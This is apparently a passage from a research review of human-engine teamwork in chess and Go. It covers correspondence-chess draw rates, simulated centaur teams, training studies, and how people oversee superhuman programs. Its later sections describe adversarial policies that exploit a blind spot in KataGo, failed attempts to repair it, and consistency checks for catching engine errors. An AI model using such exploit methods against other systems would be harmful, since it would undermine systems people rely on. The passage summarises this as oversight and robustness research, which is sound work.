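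Edwards's main example from the final is a 119-move game against Sergey Osipov. Edwards wanted to force Black to advance one pawn step by step, until Black's position was so stretched that White could break through on the other side of the board. He forced the first step on move 71. He estimated that forcing the next step would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried another plan, but the game was still drawn. In Carter's (2022) interview, *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, he said that he had spent thousands of hours on this game and that the engine's evaluations were wrong on most moves.

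This would be better evidence if he had won, because we would also expect a long and skillful attempt to end in a draw if White never had a winning advantage.

The Lobanov game is ambiguous too. Edwards credits the win to an idea of his own, but he also writes that he beat Lobanov so easily partly because sanctions prevented Russian players from obtaining powerful computers. His own two servers together examined nearly 100 million positions a second.

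Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, thought hardware mattered less. When Nastasio interviewed him for *Talking modern correspondence chess* (2018), Morrow was ranked ninth in the country and still used a computer he had owned since 2008. He said copying an engine could earn a player a decent rating but would not take them to the top. He sorted the possible moves by piece, played out the engine's plans, went back to look for alternatives and made the engine examine moves that neither had considered. He also searched opponents' old games for openings that nobody had properly tested against them.

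But Morrow expected this work to stop being worthwhile. He predicted that players would soon be able to assemble a set of safe openings and never lose a game. The results of the later finals look much like what he predicted, whether or not the players who draw every game are doing the work he described.

### What a table full of draws can show

Near-universal draws could mean that the person contributes nothing or that the person prevents losses. If a modern engine with days to think never makes a losing mistake, the person is redundant, and someone who always copied its first choice would draw every game. But if the engine still makes a losing mistake in one game out of 50 and a careful player catches it each time, that player will also draw every game, and the crosstables will be the same.

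Play may be near its ceiling. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote in the nineteenth century that experts agreed a game should end in a draw with proper play on both sides. If that is right, extra skill stops affecting the score once neither side makes a losing mistake.

Entering unaided engines in the same event would distinguish between these accounts. Some people believe they could draw with correspondence masters by running Stockfish on a laptop. Edwards has challenged them to prove it, and nobody appears to have done so under championship conditions.

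Even then, an advantage would be hard to detect. If a share D of all games are draws and one side wins every decisive game, that side scores

S = 1 − D/2

*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) gives a draw rate of about 98% for many tournaments. At that rate, a side that won every decisive game would score 51%, a lead of about 7 Elo points. At the 74% rate of the 24th final, it would have scored 63%, a lead of more than 90 points. So when nearly all games are drawn, a team could be much better than an unaided engine at finding good moves and still score almost the same.

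Luck becomes an unlikely explanation for a team's results after roughly six wins without a loss. With two decisive games in every hundred, even a team that won all of them would need about 300 games to collect six wins, and a player in a world championship final plays only 16.

The unbroken run of draws in the 34th final is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true share of decisive games is q, the chance of none in n independent games is (1 − q)^n, or about e^(−qn), which falls to 5% when qn is about 3. The 95% upper bound on q is therefore about 3/n. If the 34th final has 136 games, like most of its predecessors, about 73 had finished by August 2026, and the bound is about 4%. The draws are therefore consistent with a decisive share of 3%, the figure for the 32nd final once Bock's games are removed.

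The real uncertainty is greater because finished games are not a random sample. Players can agree to a draw early, as Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba did after 15 moves in the 33rd final. A player with winning chances will usually play on until the opponent resigns, so decisive games may be among the last to finish. The games are also not independent, since one player who drops out can produce a dozen decisive results.

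Players also choose to draw. Edwards aimed for quick draws in all eight of his games with Black and got them. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on Chess.com, 77 of the 119 draws in that final came by agreement. Some of those positions may have held winning chances that neither player thought worth months of work.

### Attempts to bring back decisive games

The ICCF has mostly tried to rank players despite the draws. In 2023 it adopted a rating system designed by Glickman, because long runs of draws had left the top players' ratings almost stationary. The system assumes that draws become more likely as players get stronger. If we ignore the advantage of playing White, the chances of a win, a loss and a draw for a player of strength a against one of strength b are in the proportions

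e^a : e^b : e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)(a + b)/2)

For two equal players, a draw is e^(β₀ + β₁a) times as likely as a win by a given player, so a positive β₁ makes draws more common among the highest-rated players. This model improves the ICCF's inferences from results, but it does not give players a new way to win.

Tie-breaks have the same limitation. The 24th final used the Sonneborn-Berger rule, which weighs results by the opponents' scores, and the 29th used the Baumbach rule, which counts wins first. Neither helps when the tied players have identical records. *Report of the World Tournament Director* (Staroske, 2025) lists several events that settle any remaining tie in favor of the player with the lower starting rating, and a Cuban event that favors the higher-rated player. The ICCF has also reduced how much a player's death can affect an event. Since January 2026, most unfinished games of a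 player who dies during an individual event go to adjudication, although a win can be claimed without the usual supporting analysis.

Other proposals would give partial credit for an advantage. In 2015 Nickel suggested awarding three-quarters of a point for stalemating the opponent, or for finishing with a knight or bishop against a bare king. He guessed that this would affect about one draw in ten. A 78-game tournament that began in November 2025 is testing a related system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win scores 5–0, a draw with extra material 3–1 and an equal draw 2–2, and the organizers use these points to break ties. Rutar expects White to avoid lifeless openings, while one critic predicted that players would become more cautious and stop sacrificing material. No results appear to have been published.

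More radical changes alter the game itself. The ICCF's 2026 rules create a world championship in Chess 960, also called Fischer random chess. Shuffling the starting position makes opening libraries much less useful, but players can still use engines. The final of an earlier Chess 960 World Cup took almost four years and still needed an extra tie-break, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026).

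Another correspondence server, LSS, began trials in 2022 in which Black could not castle kingside but received the full point for a draw, so every game had a winner. In the forum thread *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, the English grandmaster Nigel Robson called the games demanding and exciting and found White slightly easier to play, but he had too few results to judge whether the rule was fair. Larry Kaufman, who had tested the idea with engines, thought newer engines favored White and suggested barring White from castling queenside to correct this.

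The ICCF has also started an event in which players must begin from deliberately unbalanced openings. Before the results were in, one participant, Harvey Williamson, predicted in Jouni (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*, that 99% of the games would be decisive. Even if he is right, a win may be due more to the opening than to the player, unless both players get a turn on the better side.

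## Experiments and simulations of human-engine teams

Tournament organizers never ran a team's own engine without its people, so nobody can say exactly what the people added. A simulation avoids this problem by replacing the person with a program, which can play any number of games with or without a partner. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated teams of one human-like program and one engine. They tested synergy directly by also running each member alone against the same opponent.

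### A team made of two programs

The human-like program is Maia, a neural network that predicts the move a person of a given rating would play. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used AlphaZero's design but trained the network on human games from the website Lichess. They also removed the search, so Maia does not look ahead and plays the move it rates as most likely for a human. They made nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each was best at predicting players near its own level. Weakening an ordinary engine does not have the same effect, since Stockfish generally became worse at predicting even weak players when they limited its search depth.

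Shoresh and Loewenstein used the 1900 version of Maia, which matches the human move more than half the time. They paired it with Leela, an open-source engine built like AlphaZero and trained only on games against itself. Leela also played without search. For the first experiment, they chose a Leela network about as strong as Maia.

In each position, both programs propose a move. If they agree, the team plays that move. If they differ, a third program, the manager, picks one of the two; it can't propose a move of its own. Each team played 1,000 games from 500 openings against Stockfish 11 on a very weak setting. The last column below uses the Elo formula to convert each team's score into a rating difference from that opponent.

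| Who chose the moves | Score | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −106 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | −71 |
| Team, expert manager at its shallowest search | 0.4775 | −16 |
| Team, expert manager at its best | 0.501 | +1 |
| Team, manager trained on outcomes | 0.5435 | +30 |
| Team, near-oracle | 0.799 | +240 |

A manager that chose at random scored between the two partners, so mixing two styles did not help by itself. All the other managers produced synergy.

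### Why knowing the partners helped

The expert manager was Stockfish 14, which evaluated both proposed moves and chose the one it rated higher. Playing alone at its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.942 against this opponent. As a manager it scored at most 0.501, and deeper search barely helped. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since a manager can't choose a good move when both proposals are bad. But the trained manager had the same two partners and scored 0.5435, so the expert must also have been choosing badly.

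The expert evaluated moves on a wrong assumption about who would play the later moves. In reinforcement learning, Q^π(s, a) is the expected result of playing move a in position s and then following policy π, a rule for choosing moves, for the rest of the game. The expert picked the move with the higher Q^expert, which is the expected result if the expert itself plays every later move. Maia and Leela will play those moves, so the team's result depends on Q^team.

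Suppose one proposed move is a sacrifice that wins if White follows it with five precise moves, and the other keeps a small, safe advantage. The expert chooses the sacrifice, but its weaker partners miss the third of those moves and lose. Shoresh and Loewenstein compare this to the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of well-informed people to overestimate what others know.

The trained manager learned Q^team from the results of practice games. Whenever Maia and Leela proposed different moves in these games, the researchers played the rest of the game twice, once after each move, with the current manager choosing between the two engines' moves at later disagreements. They trained the next version on the outcomes and repeated the process. The manager received only the position as input, not the proposed moves, so it had to learn which kinds of position suited which partner.

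The manager still learned something about chess, although nobody had shown it how the pieces move. Its network gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces. The researchers found no simple rule behind its choices. Familiar concepts such as material, pawn structure and the king's freedom to move did not clearly separate the positions in which it chose Maia from those in which it chose Leela. A linear model trained in the same way learned to choose the same partner every time.

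The trained manager's lead over the expert is less certain than the paper suggests. The reported z-score of 2.95 matches a comparison with the expert's shallowest setting, which scored 0.4775. The same calculation against the expert's best score gives about 1.9, which is borderline for statistical significance. The trained manager had also practiced against the opponent it faced in the test, so part of its advantage may have come from knowing the opponent and not only the partners.

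### What the near-oracle could see

When the partners disagreed on a move, the near-oracle played out both options to the end of the game, using the actual opponent program and the stronger partner, and chose the move with the better result. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude from its score of 0.799 that there is much room for synergy.

But this much foresight would help even if neither partner had special strengths. Suppose a player wins 40% of games and loses the rest, and an oracle sees how three independent continuations end before choosing one. The chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The near-oracle's score shows that winning paths existed among the moves the partners proposed. It is much weaker evidence that a person could have recognized those paths during a game.

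### When the engine is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same Maia with three stronger versions of Leela. They also strengthened the opponent so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. With the smallest gap between the partners, both practical managers improved on Leela alone, but this time the expert did better than the trained manager. With the two larger gaps, neither practical manager produced synergy. The evidence that knowing the partners matters more than knowing chess therefore comes from the earlier, near-equal team.

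The near-oracle still did, and it rarely chose Maia. It seems that a weak partner can make a few valuable contributions to a strong one, but that a manager has great difficulty finding them.

For example, suppose Maia's move is right in 2 of every 100 disagreements with Leela. A manager that recognizes 80% of those cases but wrongly prefers Maia in 10% of the others will override Leela about 11 times and be right fewer than 2 times. To reach the earlier example's break-even rate of five good overrides in seven, the manager would have to wrongly prefer Maia in fewer than 0.7% of the other cases.

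These managers had to choose immediately, but a person in a real team can have the engine examine a suspected move before deciding whether to override. With enough time, a person who often misjudges which moves to check can still avoid most bad overrides.

### What a simulated person leaves out

Maia remained fairly human-like when it played alongside Leela. In 10,000 cases where the two engines disagreed on a move, Maia chose captures, checks and castling more often than Leela did, as people tend to. People are also reluctant to move pieces backwards, but Maia did not avoid such moves more than Leela did.

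However, Maia does not get tired or worry about losing. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the fastest games and, when testing Maia, also excluded moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, so they did not check how well it imitates people who are short of time. Maia's proposed move also does not depend on Leela's, whereas a person who sees the engine's choice may give in to it or stubbornly resist it. Naroditsky did both within two games.

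In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had eight club players each play hand-and-brain chess with a 1500-rated Maia. In this form of chess, one partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the other (the hand) chooses a move with it. The players chose their role on every turn, and Maia took the other. They switched roles on 133 of the 381 turns analyzed. Yang, one of the researchers, reports in *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* that the players switched more often in complex positions and found the constant choosing tiring.

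The players won five games and drew three, but their average trust in Maia was only 2.87 out of 6. The results can't show whether choosing roles helped, because nobody played without Maia. The opponents were programs rated close to each player, and the players' ratings ran from 400 to 2200, so a novice with a 1500-rated partner should have won easily.

People can also resist good advice. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024), in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to judge 20 positions, choosing from four evaluations. The players then saw a human adviser's answers and could revise their own. One adviser was a master rated 2335, who was right 75% of the time, and the other was a casual player, who was right 15% of the time. When players disagreed with advice they knew came from the master, they kept their own answer about half the time.

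After the master's advice, the higher-rated half of the players improved from 41.8% to 50.8% correct and the lower-rated half from 31.2% to 42.5%, so augmentation was about 9 and 11 percentage points, respectively. Synergy was about −24 and −33 points, because a player who always copied the master would have scored 75%. These averages include players who had not been told which adviser they had and so had more reason to doubt the advice. None of the advisers was an engine, and chess players may well trust an engine more than they trust a master.

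### Engines that suit weaker partners

The expert manager did poorly because it chose moves that its partners could not follow up, and an engine that advises a person can do the same.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models how soon a player loses the thread of an engine's best line. If the best move is better than the second best by Δ hundredths of a pawn, the player finds it with probability

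p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is about 10 for an expert and 100 for a beginner. With a gap of half a pawn, an expert finds the best move 99% of the time and a beginner 62%. If the gap is the same on each of the next eight half-moves, including the opponent's replies, the expert has a 95% chance of foreseeing the whole line and the beginner a 2% chance. Barthelemy took the values of Δ₀ from earlier research and did not test the model on players.

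Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built engines for weak partners. In one format, each side had a strong engine and a Maia engine that imitates an 1100-rated amateur. A coin toss before each move decided which of the two played it, and they could not consult. One side used Leela as its strong engine, and the other used one of the new designs.

The most successful design considered every outcome of the next two coin tosses and chose the move with the best average result. Its team scored 66.5% of the points against Leela's team, although the design scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. In a hand-and-brain format, a different design scored about 60% as the brain, although it scored only 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess. Hamade and colleagues based each result on at least 1,000 games.

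In the coin-toss games, the winning design lost about 0.2 percentage points more winning probability per move on its own moves than Leela did, but its Maia lost 0.84 points less per move than Leela's Maia. The design did this partly by leaving its partner easier positions and partly by setting traps for the opposing team's weak player. Easier positions would help a person who takes an engine's advice against any opponent, while traps would help only against opponents who fall for them.

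The advantage shrank with less familiar partners. Hamade and colleagues tested the same design with 23 programs that each imitated a particular Lichess player. The design's median score fell to 53.3%, though it was clearly ahead with 18 of them. Another design, which had learned by playing alongside Maia, lost to Leela when its partner was instead a weakened Stockfish of about Maia's strength. It had apparently adapted to Maia's style as well as its level.

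These experiments show that the strongest engine is not always the best partner, but no people took part in them. They also can't test for synergy, because the coin toss makes the weaker partner play half the moves and nobody ran the strong engine alone against the same opposing team.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested a similar idea with real players. They considered an engine that makes one move for a player, who then plays on alone. The engine should choose the move with the highest Q^human, the expected result if a person with the player's rating plays the rest of the game. They estimated Q^human with a network trained on 256 million positions from Lichess games.

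In simulations from random positions, these tailored moves won more often than Stockfish's first choice by just over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. Detecting such small effects with people would have taken tens of thousands of games, so Narayanan and colleagues selected 100 positions in which their model predicted that the tailored move would do at least 20 points better than Stockfish's.

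Twenty players each played 30 games from these positions against a program that imitated a human of suitable strength. Each game started just after Stockfish's move, the tailored move or the move from the original human game. Below a rating of 2000, the players did significantly better after tailored moves than after either of the other two. At the lowest level, the advantage over Stockfish's moves was more than 35 points. Above 2000, tailored moves did no better than Stockfish's, although the model had predicted a gain there too.

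This is good evidence that the objectively best move can be poor advice for a weaker player, but the selected positions greatly exaggerate how often that matters. The researchers also chose the moves using the same kind of model as the opponent, so some tailored moves may have worked as traps for it. The players had to accept the moves, so the experiment does not show what would happen if an engine only suggested them.

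Tailoring moves to the player matters less as the engine helps more often. In simulated games, tailored moves beat Stockfish's for 800-rated players even when the engine made half of the moves. For 2400-rated players, tailored moves were better only when the engine made about 5% of the moves or fewer. Freestyle and correspondence players can consult an engine on every move, so they have little need for moves they could follow up without it.

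### A suggested move or an alert

An engine can also help without choosing a move. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared suggested moves with alerts in an experiment they describe in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with master titles. Each played full games under three conditions. A program revealed the best move at certain critical moments in some games, only flagged such moments as important in others, and gave no help in the rest.

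Suggested moves improved the immediate decision more than alerts did, but players who received them made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the unaided moves that followed. Alerts improved both the immediate decision and the moves after it. Both kinds of help led to better results than no help. Expert players got more than 70% as much benefit from alerts as from suggested moves, while weaker players gained less from alerts.

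Play may have declined after a suggested move because players stopped thinking for themselves, as one participant admitted, or because the engine's move led to positions they did not understand, the problem Narayanan and colleagues studied. The slower play fits the second explanation better, since we would expect players to move faster if they had stopped trying. The results of Narayanan and colleagues also support it. None of their participants had chosen the last move before they took over, so a difference in effort at that point cannot explain why the weaker ones did worse after Stockfish's moves. Both explanations could still be partly right.

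A player who receives an alert also learns that there is something to find. Recognizing the few decisions that mattered was the hard part in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulations, and in this experiment the program did it for the player. A person who oversees an engine instead needs alerts that mark when the engine itself is likely to be wrong, which the experiment did not test. It also had no condition in which the engine played alone, so it measured augmentation and not synergy.

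### Help on demand and later skill

Poulidis and Bastani, with Osbert Bastani, also studied how help affects a player's own skill. More than 200 chess-club students trained for 12 weeks on a platform with quizzes, test games and practice games against an engine adjusted to their level. Poulidis's project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes two randomly assigned groups. Both received alerts at critical positions and feedback after their moves. One group could also press a button at any time to see the best move and an explanation.

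Students without the button improved by 64%, and students with it by 30%. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, students used the button sparingly at first but were pressing it every three to four moves by the end. The gap between the groups remained in tests some weeks later. Strong players overused the button too. Students who played because they enjoyed chess showed somewhat more restraint.

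Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is good evidence that the button itself reduced learning. The reason is less certain. The researchers think students skipped the effort that builds skill, and they found the greatest harm when students asked for help with positions that were difficult but within their reach. But students chose when to press the button, so that comparison was not randomized. Students with the button also completed fewer training games than the other group, and less practice could explain some of the gap.

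The researchers recommend limiting or delaying help, but the study did not test a button with a limit or a delay. It also had no randomly assigned group without the platform. Glessmer (2026) notes that both groups learned more than students outside the study, who may have differed from the participants in other ways. Many of the students with the button seem to have had doubts about it. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% chose no tips at all, which was the most common answer.

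## Studies of people learning from and checking stronger engines

A button that reveals the best move can slow a student's learning, but players more often practice against an engine or use it to analyze their games afterwards. Players who improve this way may also get better at judging an engine's moves, although neither skill guarantees the other. A player can copy good moves without understanding them, and someone who would lose every game to an engine can still notice a particular kind of mistake in its play.

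### Chess computers as training partners

Home chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had almost no access to them until 1989. In a working paper that became *Training with AI* (2023), Gaessler and Piezunka used this delay as a natural experiment. They followed the ratings of 19,285 tournament players from the two regions between 1970 and 2000 and tested whether Western players gained an advantage during that gap.

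The researchers found a Western advantage of about 11 Elo points, which raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. The regions had followed similar trends before 1977, and the advantage disappeared after 1989, so a lasting difference between the regions is an unlikely explanation. The gains went mainly to players weaker than the best machine on sale at the time. They were also larger in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. The researchers knew where players lived but not who owned a machine, so regular users probably gained more than 11 points.

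The evidence that players chose better moves is weaker. Gaessler and Piezunka graded 21 million moves with Stockfish and found that the average error fell by about 0.004 pawns, which is well within the range of chance. The improvement was clearer in games with White, but the difference between the colors was not statistically significant either. A larger improvement with White would make sense, because early machines always opened the same way when they had White, so people usually took White themselves.

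Gaessler and Piezunka also suspected that training against a machine, which never gets tired, would prepare players poorly for human opponents, who do. They checked this in 93,306 games between Western and Soviet players. A blunder by the opponent raised a player's chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to chess computers and by 29.6 points for players with access. They concluded that people who trained with computers did not learn to exploit human mistakes.

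Their figures support a milder conclusion. Players with access still benefited from blunders almost as much as other players did, and they were more likely to win whether or not the opponent blundered. Some of the 2.8-point difference may be a ceiling effect, since a player who already wins more often has less to gain from an opponent's mistake.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any person, chose its own move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The researchers then scored the human decision as

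Quality = 100 − (W_engine − W_human)

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the decision scores 97.

The average quality of Go play barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose quickly. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The best evidence that the new programs caused the improvement comes from an earlier study led by Shin, which had a comparison group. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

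Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game after 2016. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before in their records. These novel moves improved by about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.6 for other moves. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored 0.61 points less than other moves on average, and afterwards they scored only 0.09 less.

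The researchers also tested whether the professionals had simply memorized the engine's moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60% showed a similar improvement in quality. Quality also rose for moves after move 20, by which point 99% of games differed from all earlier games, and for replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record hardly changed the trend in novelty.

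These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, reciting a sequence from the start of the game, but they are weaker evidence that players understand the moves. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner of the board, and a position that is new as a whole can contain a familiar corner. A player could therefore improve in new positions by memorizing many such sequences. KataGo also scored the moves, so a move could score well because it resembled the style of the programs that professionals had been studying. *Hybrid Social Learning in Human-Algorithm Cultural Transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people's moves match those of a program of this kind.

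### Has play become less varied or less skillful?

If everyone learns from the same few programs, they might all end up playing alike. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, measured the variety of the first two moves in 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. If p_i is the share of games with opening i, the effective number of openings is

D = e^(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

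D, the effective number of openings, is 10 if ten openings are equally popular and 1 if everyone plays the same one. Players have used 256 different pairs of opening moves over the four centuries, but most are so rare that D is only about 11.

Variety reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so superhuman programs can't have caused that decline. Beheim observed that the decline happened as many small communities of players merged into a few large ones. Variety rose moderately when the programs arrived. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but its yearly rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level.

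Beheim also traced openings beyond two moves, to a depth of seven. One popular family had branched into many continuations in the internet era and narrowed again in the years after AlphaGo. This doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues' finding that novel moves came earlier, because nearly all players can adopt the same new moves.

Bilalić and colleagues analyzed 11.6 million moves from the games of each year's top 20 chess players, top 20 juniors and top 20 players over 65, from 1985 to 2021. Move quality mostly improved steadily. Juniors improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet spread, but the neural-network engines of the late 2010s brought no clear improvement. The top players' accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that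 rise over the same period will be correlated.

The top players and juniors then played worse in 2020 and 2021. They may have lost skill, but the pandemic disrupted tournaments in those years, and older players' decisions improved from the late 2010s up to 2021. The randomized experiment with chess students is much better evidence that engine help can harm learning, though it tested help on demand during training, not the way professionals study.

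### Lessons from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people something that only the machine knew. AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers. The researchers defined a concept as a list of weights, v, for those numbers. For a given position they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and an inferior line that it had also examined, and looked for weights that gave a higher total along the preferred line:

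minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t at every step t

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers for positions in the better and the worse line. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, sets most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

The researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned it, and removed the 97.6% that were of no use for teaching. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because the patterns in AlphaZero's own games did not explain them better than the patterns in human games did.

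Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved. The largest improvement was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

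Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero, but it is less certain than the published error suggests.

The study also had no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson. The second set may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only that the answers tended to be unusual moves. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players this strong already look for such moves.

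In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoked Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. A strong player can follow this idea once somebody points it out, and the grandmasters' comments suggest that they often did. One, for example, explained which threat a quiet queen move prevented and which pawn advance it prepared. But the researchers themselves found it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept had in common.

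For human oversight, the scoring is a more serious limitation than the missing control group. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so a grandmaster who noticed a mistake by AlphaZero would have lost a point. The experiment therefore tested whether people could learn to agree with AlphaZero but did not test their ability to tell when to disagree.

A strong network's reasons may also be hard for people to follow because they don't resemble human reasons. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for familiar ideas, such as control of the center, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They identified these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. Explanation is one of the less studied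 topics in the chess literature that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped.

### Superhuman on average, wrong in places

People can find errors in a superhuman program without fully understanding it. After losing three games in a row to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol won the fourth and lost the fifth. In the middle of the fourth game he played an unexpected move, his 39th, and AlphaGo answered it badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote afterwards that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70% when it made the mistake, and that the estimate fell sharply only about eight moves later.

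An error like this hardly affects a program's rating. Modern Go programs learn by playing against themselves, so they get little practice in positions they never steer toward. Suppose a program badly misjudges a kind of position that arises in one normal game in 10,000. Losing every such game would lower its average score by at most 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent who could bring about this kind of position in every game would beat it almost every time.

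In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo by playing games against it. The attacking program used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early, but this worked only when KataGo played with little or no search, and a simple rule prevented it. The next attacker exploited a deeper flaw. KataGo misjudged the safety of its own large groups when they formed a closed loop, so the attacker could capture them.

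This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo took ten million search steps per move. A score of 97% would normally mean a lead of about 600 Elo points, yet the attacker lost to amateurs. Elo ratings place all players on a single scale, so they cannot represent a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

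Other leading Go programs had the same flaw, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help. The experts knew how to reach one kind of position that KataGo misplayed, but they had not become stronger than it in general.

This is good evidence that people can recognize gross errors in a superhuman program, but weaker evidence that they would find such errors unaided. Professionals had studied with programs of this kind for years, but only an automated search using a great deal of computing power found this flaw.

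### Attempts to repair the Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can explain to a novice how to defend against the attack, so the flaw looked easy to fix. They tested three repairs and trained new attackers against each repaired program.

The first repair came from KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 started a small share of the program's training games from positions that contained the dangerous loops. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker, but new attackers beat it. One used slightly different loops, and another used an unrelated trick in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

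For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained a program over nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program then learned to defend against it. The final program beat all the attackers from previous rounds, but the last attacker and one trained separately still defeated it.

| Program attacked | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
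| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

Each row of the table is for a different attacker, so the rows don't measure the effect of search alone. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 steps per move. The attackers also took little computing power to train. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

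The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. The new program reached professional strength but also misjudged the loops. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem lies in self-play, where a program only plays against an opponent that shares its blind spots.

With the repairs, the later attackers won less often than the original had against the unrepaired KataGo, and deeper search often helped the defender. But the programs did not learn to handle the attack in general. Each variation was almost a new problem for them, even though people found the new loops only subtly different from the old ones and about as easy to handle. In this narrow respect people generalized better than a machine that beats them in nearly every normal game, so a human overseer has something to contribute.

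The newest program in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has kept training since then, and a version from 2025 or 2026 may be harder to beat. But nobody appears to have published a test in which a leading Go program withstood a capable attacker trained to beat that program, so the flaw is best treated as unfixed.

### Catching an engine in a contradiction

A person can sometimes prove that an engine is wrong without knowing the correct answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, suggested looking for pairs of answers that cannot both be true.

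Suppose a Black knight on f2 gives check to a White king on h1. White's own rook on g1 and pawns on g2 and h2 occupy every square next to the king, and no piece can block a knight's check. Only the queen on e2 can capture the knight. That capture is therefore White's only legal move, so White's prospects must be the same before and after it. If an engine gives White an expected score of 75% before the capture and 45% after it, its two evaluations are inconsistent.

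The size of the contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. If two positions have the same true value v, and the engine evaluates them as a and b, then

max(|a − v|, |b − v|) ≥ |a − b| / 2

In the example, at least one of the two evaluations must be wrong by 15 points or more. A person needs to know only the rules of chess to discover this, but they still won't know which evaluation is wrong or who is winning.

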